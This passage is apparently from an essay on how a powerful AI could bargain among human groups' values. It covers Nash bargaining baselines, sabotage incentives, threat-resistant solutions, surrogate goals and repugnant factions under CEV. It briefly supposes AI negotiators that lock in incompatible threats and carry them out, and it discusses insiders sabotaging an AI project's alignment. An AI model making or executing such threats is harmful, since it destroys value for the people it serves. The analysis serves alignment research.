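The group with diminishing returns gets less than half because it loses proportionally less value than the linear group when it gives up some of the resource. If each group starts with half, moving one percentage point of the resource to the linear group raises that group's value by 2% and lowers the other's by only about 1%, so the product of their values rises. The product keeps rising until the linear group has two thirds of the resource.

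A group that is even easier to satisfy gets even less. If its satisfaction with a share *s* is *s*/(*s* + 0.001), the formula gives it about 3% of the resource, which is still enough for about 97% of full satisfaction. The linear group gets the other 97% of the resource, so both groups might reasonably be pleased.

The shares change if one of the original groups can secure something without a deal:

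| What the groups can secure without a deal | Linear group's share | Satiable group's share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither can secure anything | 67% | 33% |
| The satiable group can secure a value of 0.5 | 41% | 59% |
| The linear group can secure a value of 0.5 | 83% | 17% |

The satiable group would get a value of 0.5 from a quarter of the resource, since √0.25 = 0.5. One third was therefore already enough for it to prefer the deal to walking away. If sabotage had no downside for the group and were worth 0.5 to it, its reservation share would be a quarter, and the Nash solution would give it more than twice that.

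A group with the power to walk away or disrupt therefore gets a larger share, often much larger than it needs in order to cooperate. The formula treats the 0.5 the same whether it comes from the group's own farms or from its ability to wreck an AI project. Nash avoided this difficulty in 1950 by considering only cases where neither person can affect the other's well-being without consent. A saboteur can harm others without their consent, so groups also have a reason to make disagreement worse.

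### Gains compared with what?

The baseline can decide the outcome even when nobody is making threats. Suppose two groups are choosing between options A and B. Relative to the status quo, A is worth 2 to the first group and 10 to the second, while B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so the AI picks B.

If the AI instead measures gains from a disaster that the first group rates 100 points below the status quo and the second doesn't mind, A's product is 102 × 10 = 1,020 and B's is 104 × 6 = 624. The AI therefore picks A, even though neither group has changed its mind about A or B. Choosing B over A doubles the first group's gain when measured from the status quo but adds only 2% when measured from the disaster, while the second group loses 40% of its gain either way. The first group has lost influence because it fears a disaster that neither option would bring about.

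An AI's designers could choose among several baselines, which set each group's disagreement value. Suppose one group is a country with a leading AI company and the other is a farming community that likes the world as it is. Both have linear values and want the same resources. In this simple case, the group with the higher disagreement value gets half of the total plus half the difference between the two disagreement values, and the other group gets the rest.

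| Baseline | Value to the country | Value to the community | Country's share | Community's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.1 | 0.4 | 35% | 65% |
| The present course | 0.5 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |
| Present power | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |

A baseline of no AI favours people who are content with today's world. It disadvantages a cancer patient who will die without new medicine, because almost any deal would be a great improvement for her. No deal could improve on this baseline for someone who would prefer no AI regardless of what the AI did. A baseline of no future at all would favour people who think it better that nobody is born.

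The present course means whatever would happen if the current race continued, including any chance of catastrophe. It has the advantage of being the real alternative to a deal, but nobody knows how it would turn out. Each group would have a reason to forecast that it would do well.

Under the present-power baseline, each group would control AI resources in proportion to what it already owns and use them as it liked. The two values in the table already add up to 1, so a deal adds nothing. Groups that want different things could still gain by trading, but it may be hard to find a common plan that every group prefers to using its own share exactly as it likes. This baseline would also preserve existing inequalities.

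To prevent sabotage, a bargain has to give each group more than it could get without the bargain, including by sabotage. Suppose the designers use the present course as the baseline and give the farming community 30%. If the community could easily cause a delay that it valued at 0.34, it would still have a reason to do so, even though its share is three times its baseline. The designers could raise the baseline to match, but they would then be rewarding groups for their ability to do damage, so the baseline that prevents sabotage may be quite different from a fair one.

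### Deep Democracy

*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) proposes aligning AGI to a process that responds to every person's entire set of values. John is writing for people who would like AI to serve their own values but can't make that happen, object to it on principle, or fear the race that would follow if everyone tried.

John wants outcomes to depend on how many people care about something and how much they care, so that even very strange values have some place in the future. He also sees this as a hedge against moral error, because if one kind of good is astronomically more valuable than the others, a future with many kinds is likely to include at least some of it.

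John favours something like Nash bargaining, though the proposal doesn't specify a procedure. People would rate outcomes from 1 to 10, and the outcome whose ratings have the highest product would win. Suppose 1% of people care about the suffering of wild animals, 49% want to spread nature to other planets, and the rest don't care about either. The AI might spread forests without creatures that can suffer, or look after the animals it put there.

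Such compromises work best if people bargain over everything at once. Suppose Ann would gain 10 by winning the first of two disputes and 2 by winning the second, while Ben would gain 2 from the first and 10 from the second. If they settle each dispute separately, the formula gives each a 50% chance of winning it, so each can expect to gain 6 in total. If they settle both together, each wins the dispute that matters more to them and gains 10. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt found that the outcome also depends on whether issues are settled together or separately when bargaining is applied to moral theories, and noted that bargaining over everything at once isn't very practical.

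People can also gain by lying about their ratings. Suppose Ann honestly rates a park at 10 and a library at 8, while Ben rates them at 5 and 9. Multiplying their ratings gives the library 72 and the park 50, so the library wins. If Ann pretends that the library is worth only 1 to her, its score falls to 9 and the park wins. Nash assumed that each person fully knows the other's preferences, but an AI would have to learn them.

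One critic objected that a process "deeply" responsive to everyone sounds good almost by definition, but that any real procedure will involve trade-offs. The critic also doubted that anyone will ever choose the values of a single all-important AI, because companies sell many specialised models that mostly do what customers ask, and customers might abandon one that pursued a grand moral plan instead. Even without a central process, the critic added, states usually prefer compromise to war, and trade already directs resources towards what people want. Redistributing wealth might therefore give poor people more influence than a new voting system would.

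These are good objections to making Deep Democracy the whole of politics after AGI. They are less persuasive if one project gains overwhelming power, because somebody would then have to decide what its AI should do. The critic would prefer the project to give up its power, and that may well be better if it is possible.

Another critic had tried Nash bargaining among moral views and found the results very sensitive to the baseline. With plausible baselines, outcomes that were better for every view could be rare. John conceded the difficulty and expected that somebody, or some desirable feature of the method, would have to be sacrificed. He also accepted that joining might then not be in everyone's interest. A group that does worse by joining might have a reason for sabotage, even if the bargain gives it "some place" in the future.

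### A floor of no superintelligence

A researcher known online as davidad proposes a more definite baseline in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023). The list describes an approach, now called Safeguarded AI, that would keep powerful AI contained and use it only to find plans for limited tasks, such as preventing catastrophes or supplying clean water. People would check that each plan met a formal safety specification, and a built-in timer would let them change course.

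davidad wants these plans to aim for something as close as possible to a fair *Pareto improvement*, a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one person better off. His reasons are partly moral and partly practical, since engineers and governments need to feel good about the project and be able to work together without hiding their goals. He would collect different specifications from everyone with a stake and look for a Nash bargaining solution "with respect to the random dictator policy", meaning that if the parties didn't agree, one of them, drawn by lot, would choose.

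davidad later explained that the winner of the draw could choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence, so it could not make anyone worse off than they would be in that world. If that world is worth nothing to the linear and satiable groups that were dividing a resource, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each. Bargaining from those values gives the satiable group about 37% of the resource, a little more than the third it got when both started from zero.

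Such a floor would protect groups that mainly want AI not to ruin their lives. It would do less to satisfy a rival state that hopes to win the race, because that state may expect much more from sabotage than from a world without superintelligence.

Some people might also reject every possible plan. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that anything a powerful AI does, including nothing, will make things worse for someone in any large group. If everyone's moral preferences count, a single person who believes that creating superintelligence is always wrong would rule out every Pareto improvement. davidad asks only for something "as close as possible" to a Pareto improvement, which leaves room for a solution but no longer guarantees that nobody ends up worse off. The limited tasks and the timer make this problem less serious, since losing a dispute about one temporary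 plan matters less than losing one about the whole future.

### When the groups disagree about facts

Groups with different values often also have different beliefs about the world, and these beliefs affect how much each group gets. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as nations, that might build an AI together instead of racing to build separate ones. He asks how the AI should behave so that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, when each party judges by its own expectations.

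In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the color.

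More generally, the AI starts with a weight for each party and multiplies it by the probability that the party's beliefs assigned to what the AI has observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1. After a second, independent observation of the same kind, the ratio is 81 to 1, and after five it is 59,049 to 1. Critch proves that every efficient policy must shift priorities this way. The Nash solution is efficient, so an AI that implemented it would have to do the same.

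Alice and Bob both expect 27, but there is only one cake, and one of them will get nothing once the robot sees its colour. Suppose a religious community confidently expects a miracle within ten years, and agrees to have more influence over the AI if it happens and less if it doesn't. After ten years without a miracle, the community may have almost no influence. The bargain looked good when the community made it, but the community could now have as much reason for sabotage as if it had never been included.

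Satiable groups face less of this risk. If half a cake were worth 28 to each of Alice and Bob, both would prefer a certain half to a bet worth 27. A robot that started with equal weights would then cut the cake in half whatever its colour. Linear groups could protect themselves by agreeing on a minimum weight for each party, though they would expect to give up some value by doing so.

Efficiency alone doesn't make a deal acceptable. As Critch points out, a policy of serving Alice and ignoring Bob is efficient, because no change can help Bob without making Alice worse off. A workable deal would also have to give each party more than it could get on its own and discourage both from exaggerating how much they could get alone. The proof assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she may want to offer him some control over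 the AI in exchange for that evidence before they settle on a policy.

### Other ways to combine values

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a well-known alternative to Nash's solution from a different set of four axioms. This alternative gives each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

When the linear and satiable groups both start from zero, this gives the satiable group 38% of the resource instead of 33%, and each group gets about 62% of its best possible result. When the satiable group can secure 0.5 without a deal, it gets 59% of the resource under either solution. In this example, changing the baseline affects the split much more than changing the formula.

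The two solutions differ more sharply when one group's share is capped. Suppose both solutions split a resource evenly between two linear groups, and then a law forbids the first group from taking more than half. Nash's solution stays the same, because independence requires that removing unchosen options not change the outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution cuts the first group's share to one third, because the most that group could get has halved. The first group would object that the law still allows it half, and the second could reply that a group that can hope for less has a weaker claim.

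An AI could instead choose whichever option would beat every other in a head-to-head vote, but a united 51% could then impose something it barely wanted on a 49% that hated it. Adding up everyone's utilities accounts for how strongly people feel, but it requires a common scale, and the equal-variance scale already discussed favours people with spiky preferences.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives an extreme example of this with Bob, who accepts exactly one outcome and thinks all the others equally bad. A powerful AI could build any of countless successors that differ in tiny details, so suppose it has 10²⁴ options. After rescaling, the gap between Bob's one good outcome and the rest is about a trillion. If eight billion ordinary people each had a gap of 2 and all opposed him, their total would be 16 billion. Bob's preference would outweigh theirs by more than sixty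 to one, and he would get his outcome even if everyone else thought it the worst possible one.

A Nash-bargaining AI would treat Bob very differently. Suppose the outcome Bob wants would leave each of the other eight billion people with no gain from the bargain. If the AI could use a lottery, it would maximize the product of everyone's gains by giving Bob's outcome about a one in eight billion chance. Without a lottery, any other outcome would give Bob no gain and make the product zero. The AI would then have to leave him out of the calculation or let him block everything else.

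### Which compromises do people think are best?

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested whether ordinary people prefer the highest sum or the highest product. They asked American adults to imagine a health department choosing among three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups. Depending on the story, the benefits were shorter waits, shorter journeys, longer lives or cheaper medical visits.

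In one story, a proposal would save the three groups $1, $101 and $101 on each visit, while another would save each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has a far higher product (132,651 against 10,201). Participants had to say which proposal was the best compromise.

The researchers used 18 sets of numbers for which the two rules disagreed. Some participants saw only the numbers, while others also saw an area chart, which made the sum easy to judge, a volume chart, which made the product easy to judge, or both. Each version of the experiment produced 216 answers:

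| What participants saw | Chose the highest product | Chose the highest sum | Chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) | 63 (29%) |
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) | 25 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) | 33 (15%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) | 34 (16%) |

Support for the product was highest among participants who saw only the chart designed to show the sum, so the charts don't seem to have simply pushed people towards a particular rule. Participants also preferred the product to a rule based only on the worst-off group, and to sums with a penalty for inequality.

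The answers from people who saw only numbers are less reliable. When both rules favoured the same proposal, these people picked it only 42% of the time, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. People who saw charts picked it between 64% and 76% of the time. Some participants may have struggled with the arithmetic, although that wouldn't explain why the product was so much more popular than the sum.

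The two rules often agree. Moore and colleagues found that the rules disagreed in about 17% of cases with randomly chosen numbers between 1 and 101. In three existing collections of moral judgements, they disagreed in 15%, 1% and 0.7% of cases. These rates depend heavily on how the researchers turned the judgements into numbers.

The experiments give some evidence that people would consider a Nash-bargaining target fair, at least in the United States. But the participants were judging other people's gains and had nothing to lose themselves. The groups in the stories also couldn't get more by refusing a proposal. A group that could secure 59% of a resource by bargaining hard might give much less weight to what onlookers thought was the best compromise.

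## Does bargaining reward groups that make threats?

Nash's 1950 formula measures each party's gains relative to what would happen if they failed to agree. In 1953 he extended the model to let the parties' threats determine that outcome. Each party first commits to a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. They then bargain, and the Nash solution divides the gains over what would happen if both threats were carried out.

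Suppose A and B have 10 units to divide, both have linear values, and neither gets anything without a deal. Each then gets 5. Suppose instead that A can commit to an act that, if there is no deal, would leave A at −1 and B at −5. Their combined total would be −6 without a deal and 10 with one, so a deal creates a gain of 16. Each receives half of the gain, so A gets −1 + 8 = 7 and B gets −5 + 8 = 3. A gets 2 more units than before without carrying out the act, because B believes that A would do it.

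A threat therefore helps the party making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the other side more. If B could add a threat that would leave B worse off by 1 and A by 5, both would start from −6 and each would get 5 again. The *threat point* is the outcome if both sides carry out the threats they settle on. They settle on threats when neither could get a better deal by switching.

### Worse off than with no deal

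To justify this solution, Nash added two axioms about threats, which Treutlein reviews in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. The first is that a party can't gain by losing some of its possible threats. The second is that, for each party, there is some way to limit both sides to a single threat each without making that party better off.

The first axiom can fail. Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, rejects a similar axiom using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. If a driver whose car had no steering wheel is given one, her opponent can demand that she swerve some of the time, so the extra option makes her worse off. A commenter replied that a driver who can choose her policy in advance could still commit to going straight. In Nash's model, every player can commit in advance.

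Treutlein also shows that a party can do worse under Nash's threat solution than if nobody had bargained at all. In his example, two players get 3 each if both do what is best for themselves. If they cooperate, the Nash solution measured from (3, 3) gives them 4 each. But the second player can threaten an act that would leave the first at −3 and the second at 2. Measured from (−3, 2), the solution gives the first player 2.5 and the second 4.75. The first player gets 5.5 more than if the threat were carried out, but 0.5 less than with no deal.

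Treutlein doubts that this is a good guide to bargaining between humans, who often can't commit to an act they would regret. He also thinks rational parties should refuse to give in to coercion, and so shouldn't measure their gains relative to an outcome the other side has threatened to cause.

### Why groups would prepare for sabotage

Diffractor points out that bargaining from threats encourages everyone to invent nastier ways of hurting each other, even if nobody ever uses them. Suppose one person acquires a way to harm another that he would neither gain nor lose by using, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid it. The first person can then demand $500 not to use it.

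An AI project that shared influence in this way would give excluded groups a reason to acquire the means of sabotage. Suppose A starts without any threat and can spend 0.5 units to place an insider at an AI laboratory. If this gives A the threat in the first example, A gains 2 units by spending 0.5. B then has a reason to do the same. If it does, each gets 5 units again but has spent 0.5, and both have an insider who could wreck the project. Either insider could act without orders or make a mistake. A third group that refuses on principle to prepare for sabotage would lose influence to A and B.

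These payments may not be needed to prevent sabotage. In the first example, carrying out the threat would leave A at −1, so A would be better off accepting nothing. Its reservation share is therefore zero, but Nash's threat solution gives it 70%.

### Compensation or extortion?

Suppose a new data centre would take the water that a fishing village depends on, and the village asks the developer for 1 unit to make up for the lost fish. Another group would lose nothing from the project but employs skilled hackers, and it asks for 1 unit not to attack the data centre. Both payments would buy cooperation, but only the village's would compensate for a loss that the project causes.

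Forethought suggests a way to tell a threat from a trade. Both parties to an ordinary trade can agree that neither the deal nor the means of enforcing it makes the world worse. The victim of a threat may think it made the world worse, whether or not he gives in. For example, Alice, who doesn't care about animals, might threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob, who does care, hands over some of his resources. Whatever Bob decides, he will probably wish that Alice had never been involved.

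The developer would certainly wish that about the hackers, but it might wish the same about the village, since without the village it could take the water for free. To separate the two cases, someone has to decide who was entitled to the water. Treutlein notes that the difference between extortion and fair trade depends on which outcome we treat as the default. The village is asking for compensation if the default is a world without the data centre, but for money not to stand in the way if the default is a finished data centre. An excluded group could see the developer as the one making threats, because the developer is telling it to accept the terms on offer or live under an AI that ignores it.

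One practical test is whether a group's claim would survive if the group lost all power to do harm. The village would still have a claim for its lost fish, but the hackers would have none, because all they offer is to refrain from harm. The test also protects lawful refusal. Engineers who want better terms before joining the project are not inflicting a loss, because the developer was never entitled to their work.

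The test is harder to apply to a rival state that threatens to disable a project because it fears conquest. If that state were disarmed, it would have an even stronger claim to protection but would probably get less. Any payment to the armed state would therefore be partly to protect its safety and partly a reward for having missiles, and the negotiators might never agree on the proportions. The test also doesn't settle which losses count. Someone who regards all superintelligence as an outrage would feel wronged by it even without the power to threaten anyone, but if the developer paid everyone who was outraged, many people would start claiming to be.

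Fair compensation may also be less than a group's reservation share. Better security and a greater chance of punishment would lower the reservation share without rewarding anyone for being dangerous.

### When someone carries out a threat

In Nash's model, nobody has to carry out a threat, because the parties know each other's preferences and commitments and always reach a deal. Real parties can misjudge each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies conflict between powerful AIs, warns in a 2026 research agenda that AIs able to make binding commitments might lock in incompatible demands. For example, if A and B each commit to carrying out a threat unless they receive 7 of the 10 units, and neither learns of the other's commitment in time, both will carry out their threats.

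MacAskill and Moorhouse warn in their Forethought essay that carrying out threats could destroy much of the future's value, even if it happened rarely. On many moral views, bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, and some bad things may take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a galaxy filled with deliberate suffering is as bad as 99 flourishing galaxies are good. If groups used 1% of all galaxies to carry out threats, they would cancel the value of the other 99%. If good and bad galaxies counted equally, it would take half of all galaxies to cancel out the rest.

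The number 99 is invented, and the essay gives no estimate of how often anyone would carry out a threat. It says that its authors haven't studied the problem closely, and that little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. The essay also warns that people with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. It adds that groups might not agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and that such a system might not last.

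### Baselines that ignore threats

As one remedy, Diffractor proposes basing the disagreement point instead on what each side would actually choose to do if negotiations broke down, given what the other was doing. In the first example, A would lose 1 unit and gain nothing by carrying out its threat, so it wouldn't carry it out. The disagreement point returns to zero and each side gets 5.

Diffractor calls this proposal unsatisfactory for two reasons. First, a conflict can have several stable outcomes, and nobody has a principled way to choose between them. In the game of chicken, "Ann swerves" and "Ben swerves" are both stable, and so is letting a coin decide. Second, with more than two groups, what an alliance could get on its own depends on whether the others unite against it or fight among themselves. One commenter suggested using whatever happens when bargaining fails, but then realized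 that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid.

The proposal has another limit for developers worried about sabotage, because it removes threats that a group would regret carrying out but still counts sabotage that would benefit the group. A state that would gain from crippling its rival's AI therefore has a strong baseline without bluffing.

Designers could reduce the reward for a group that makes threats by treating what it could get through disruption as a minimum that the deal must meet. Ray and Vohra (2024) do something similar for alliances. Their solution resembles Nash's, but what an alliance could get by breaking away only limits which deals are possible.

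In the earlier division between a linear and a satiable group, the satiable group's share rose from 33% to 59% because it could secure a value of 0.5 on its own. If the 0.5 were treated only as a minimum that the bargain had to meet, the group would still get 33%, because that share already meets it. The group would gain by becoming more dangerous only if it could raise its minimum above the value it gets from a 33% share. Some groups would still have an incentive to prepare for sabotage, but many would have no reason to start.

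Diffractor has since proposed a more threat-resistant solution called the *ROSE value*. In its simplest case, one party can act and the other can only pay. Suppose playing the drums is worth $40 to a man, and silence is worth $100 to his neighbour. An equal split of the gains from silence would give him $70. The ROSE value gives him only $40, to make up for not playing. If he bought a louder drum that he enjoyed no more, he would still get $40. When both parties can act, the method averages what each would get from moving first and from moving second.

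The solution fully resists only threats to do harm regardless of what the victim does. Diffractor found that conditional threats can still benefit the threatener, though in proportion to what the threatener stands to gain rather than to the harm threatened. This is a serious gap for AI alignment, because a group that threatens sabotage unless it gets a larger share is making a conditional threat. The method also depends on knowing how much the man enjoys his drums, and he has an incentive to exaggerate.

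### Refusing some unfair offers

A victim could also make threats unprofitable by sometimes refusing to give in. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. Yudkowsky imagines two programs that play four rounds of a game. Each gets 12 points if they cooperate throughout and 8 if they never do. The first program offers a deal that would give itself 14 points and the second 9. The second would gain a point by accepting, but then anyone who knew it accepted such deals would offer it the same one. It can safely accept a deal that gives it 10 points and the first program 11, because the first program would have done better by offering 12 each.

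A party can apply the same rule by accepting unfair offers at random. Suppose a fair split gives each party 5 units, and A demands 7. If B accepts slightly less than 5/7 of the time, say 70%, A expects 4.9 units and would do better to ask for 5. B expects only 2.1 units, less than the 3 it would get by always accepting, but A won't make the demand if it knows the policy in advance and cares only about its own share.

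Refusal is much worse for B if A then carries out a threat. With the threat from the first example, B can accept up to 75% of the time without making the demand profitable, because A now loses a unit as well when B refuses. At 74%, B expects only 0.92 units, since it has a 26% chance of getting −5. If the threat were to wreck the alignment of a very powerful AI, this policy would mean a 26% chance of catastrophe whenever somebody made the demand. A government might have a policy of refusing to pay ransoms, but few would take that risk, and a group that doubted the government would follow through might make the threat anyway.

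The rule also needs a definition of fairness, which Yudkowsky assumes exists. *Cooperative Oracles*, a later formal treatment, gives each player its own set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. But groups can differ so much about what is fair that they rarely reach a deal. The country with a leading AI company might demand the 80% it would get from a present-power baseline, while the farming community thinks the country's fair share is the 35% it would get from a no-AI baseline. If the country would get nothing without a deal, the community would have to refuse more than 56% of the time, even though the country might sincerely believe its demand was fair.

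Yudkowsky assumes that the two programs can read each other's code, so each knows what the other will do. He adds that a party must consider the other side's costs and alternatives, because refusal doesn't punish someone who can get the same deal elsewhere. Human groups know much less about each other. The party making a threat could also commit first to ignoring any policy of refusal. Both sides then have the same reason to be stubborn, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the victim will win.

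### Giving threats a harmless target

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann tries to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. He suggests that an agent add a *surrogate goal*, something meaningless that it didn't previously care about, in the hope that others will threaten that instead. Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and later generalised it.

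Suppose a religious community uses an AI to negotiate on its behalf and gives it a strong goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of one exact size. An extortionist who would have threatened the community's children could then threaten to make the sphere instead. The AI would treat this threat as seriously as the original and might pay just as much to prevent it. But if the talks failed and the extortionist carried out the threat, the result would be an expensive sphere rather than harm to the children.

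The extortionist must believe that the AI cares about the sphere, and the community must not secretly tell the AI to ignore such threats. The sphere must also be at least as attractive a target as the children. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann identifies private information as an obstacle, because the two sides may not know how attractive each threat is to the other. If the community makes the sphere too unattractive, the extortionist will go back to threatening the children, but if the sphere is too attractive, the community may receive threats that nobody would otherwise have made.

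Surrogate goals could protect an AI project from people who threaten it only to get something in return. They would do nothing about a rival state that wants the delay itself, since making a platinum sphere wouldn't delay the project.

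## Should groups with morally repugnant aims receive a share?

Some groups want other people to suffer as an end in itself. If an AI's designers promise every faction a share of influence, they have to decide whether to include these groups. One prominent proposal would have let a small group of this kind take almost everything.

### How a cruel minority could win

The proposal is the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The AI would give each living person a delegate, and the delegates would negotiate over what the AI should do. As in Bostrom's moral parliament, they would bargain as if a randomly drawn vote would decide the outcome. Their disagreement point is therefore a *random-dictator baseline*, in which one randomly chosen person decides everything.

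In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg imagines a few fanatics who think that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. Yudkowsky later put the problem into numbers on Arbital. Suppose 1% of people want a hell for everybody but themselves, and the other 99% want a heaven. To one of the 99%, heaven is worth 1, hell is worth −100, and a future with nothing in it is worth 0. From the lottery she would expect

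0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1 = −0.01

She would be better off accepting a future worth nothing to her, so the 1% could demand that the AI use all resources as they want in return for not creating hell.

The crueller the group's wishes, the fewer members it needs. If hell were a million times as bad as heaven is good, about one person in a million, or 8,000 people today, would be enough. The others might also have to accept something much worse than nothing. If they rated hell at −10,000 and the lottery gave it a 1% chance, they would expect 0.99 − 100 = −99.01 from the lottery, so they would vote for a guaranteed future that they rated at −99. Cederborg calls such an outcome a "lesser punishment". It can be arbitrarily bad, provided that the AI can devise something far worse.

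The fanatics in this example would create hell if they won the draw, because hell is what they want. By contrast, a group that threatens harm to extract concessions would usually rather not carry out the threat. Ignoring threats would therefore not change the fanatics' minds. Basing the disagreement point on what each side would actually do if talks failed would not help either, because the fanatics would actually try to create hell.

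Yudkowsky conceded the point in 2023, on a page that had described the parliamentary version since 2016, and called it more than enough reason not to start from a random-dictator baseline. He added that anyone who might overlook the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to build CEV. Cederborg thinks people missed it because Bostrom designed his parliament for the moral theories that one person partly believes. Hardly anyone partly believes a theory that calls for torturing the delegates of her other theories, but among eight billion people some certainly hate the rest.

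Dropping the imaginary lottery would stop the fanatics but let any united majority, however narrow, persecute everyone else. Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a majority in ordinary politics wouldn't start a civil war over something it barely wanted, whereas a powerful AI could carry out the persecution at no risk to the majority. davidad's rule that nobody may end up worse off than in a world without superintelligence would exclude hell, but it may also exclude every other outcome.

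How much this matters depends on how many people have such wishes and how bad suffering can get. If the worst suffering were only as bad as the best happiness is good, the fanatics would have to be half the population to cancel out the good. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which people accept a cost to themselves to make others worse off, apparently out of spite or envy. But burning a stranger's money in a game is far less extreme than wanting him tortured forever. Many religious people do believe that sinners deserve hell, but most of them leave the punishment to God, and some would probably change their minds if they knew more. Still, nobody can be confident that fewer than 8,000 people would keep such wishes.

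### What makes an aim repugnant?

Aims that people call "repugnant" differ in whom they harm. A sect might want to cover a lifeless planet with statues of its founder, or engage in sexual practices that disgust its neighbours but harm no one. Another community might want to beat its disobedient children and forbid its adult members to leave. The fanatics in Cederborg's example want outsiders to suffer.

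The sect has a good claim to a full share. In *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, Dworkin defends a right to moral independence, which means that people should not get less, or have less freedom, merely because others think their way of life is ignoble. The right holds even if the community would be happier without them, and even if their critics are correct. Dworkin would still let a government ban something that causes crime or serious economic damage, because that reason doesn't depend on contempt for the people who enjoy it.

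A vote on which factions are repugnant could easily violate this right. At many times and places, most people would have called atheists and homosexuals repugnant. Some vegetarians would say the same of meat-eaters today. If excluding a faction left more resources for the others, each faction would also have a selfish reason to find its rivals repugnant.

### The case for dealing with them

Even a group whose aims hurt people could hurt more of them if the bargain leaves it out. A state that persecutes its citizens may also have missiles, hackers and an AI project. If its leaders expect other people's AI to depose them, they have a strong reason to disrupt it. If alignment failed as a result, the citizens could die along with everyone else.

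Political philosophers use the term *modus vivendi* for an arrangement that opposed groups accept in order to live in peace, without agreeing that it is just. John Gray, one of its best-known defenders, reviewed a book on compromise by the Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit for The New York Review of Books. Gray quotes Margalit's opening claim that peace "can be justified without being just", and connects it with Margalit's view that politics should aim first at avoiding evils such as cruelty and humiliation. On this view, the negotiators of an AI agreement could make a deal with a persecuting state without approving of it, as long as they believed the deal would prevent something worse.

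Rawls sets a more demanding test in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, which requires a reasonable doctrine, religious or secular, to accept constitutional democracy and its idea of legitimate law. He calls a doctrine unreasonable if its followers want to settle basic political questions by the whole truth as they see it, instead of by reasons that free and equal citizens might share. The fanatics would fail this test, and so would many peaceful believers who think God's law outranks any constitution. Several governments would also fail it, and an AI agreement might be useless without them.

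Rawls was describing what citizens of a democracy owe each other when they argue about the law. He didn't intend his test as a condition for a truce, and it seems too strict for that purpose. He also doubted that a mere truce would last, because a side that grew stronger could break it. But that risk is a reason to strengthen the agreement, and it exists with reasonable parties too.

### The case against

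The people who would suffer under a deal have the strongest objections to it, but they are often absent when others make it. In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Margalit (2006), in *I. Indecent Compromise II. Decent Peace*, observes that Czechoslovakia, the victim of the coercion, was not a party to the agreement. AI developers would also be compromising at someone else's expense if they secured a persecuting state's cooperation by promising that no AI would ever help its citizens escape.

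Margalit thinks that peace can outweigh justice, but that nobody should make a *rotten compromise* to get it, whatever the consequences. According to a review on De Gruyter Brill's page for his later book, he defines this as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime. One example is the clauses in the United States Constitution that allowed slavery. A regime can be inhuman without affecting outsiders, so the ban would cover deals with some communities that want only to rule their own members.

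Margalit thinks Munich was rotten for a different reason. The agreement was with Hitler, who rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality depends. If a democratic German government had asked for the same territory in the name of the Sudeten Germans' right to self-determination, it would have been making a moral argument, though perhaps a flawed one. If Margalit is right, careful terms might not be enough to make a deal with Cederborg's fanatics acceptable, since they too deny that other people count.

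It is harder to say which other deals he would forbid. According to E-International Relations, he rules out compromise with any state that systematically humiliates its own citizens. But a review in Commonweal reports that he finds compromise with Stalin's regime more acceptable than with Hitler's, because Stalin did not deny that whole groups of people were human. *Political compromise and dirty hands* (2022) separates rotten compromises from "dirty" ones, which people ought to make even though they involve wrongdoing.

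An absolute ban on giving such groups a share is hard to defend if refusing them leaves a real chance that everyone dies, including their victims. But a deal that leaves a tyrant in power to prevent that still seems dirty. The negotiators would have wronged the tyrant's victims, and would owe them whatever protection they could get into the agreement.

Including these groups can also reward cruelty. Under the random-dictator baseline, a group gains influence in proportion to the harm it wants to do. An AI that understood everyone perfectly could detect people who only pretended to be cruel, but a movement could still gain influence by teaching its children sincere hatred.

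### Excluding an aim without excluding a person

A person with a vicious aim usually has other aims too. Harsanyi, in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, proposes to respect the other aims and ignore the vicious one. He is a utilitarian who thinks society should satisfy people's "true" preferences, meaning those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. CEV starts from a similar idea. But Harsanyi would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice even if they remained after such reflection.

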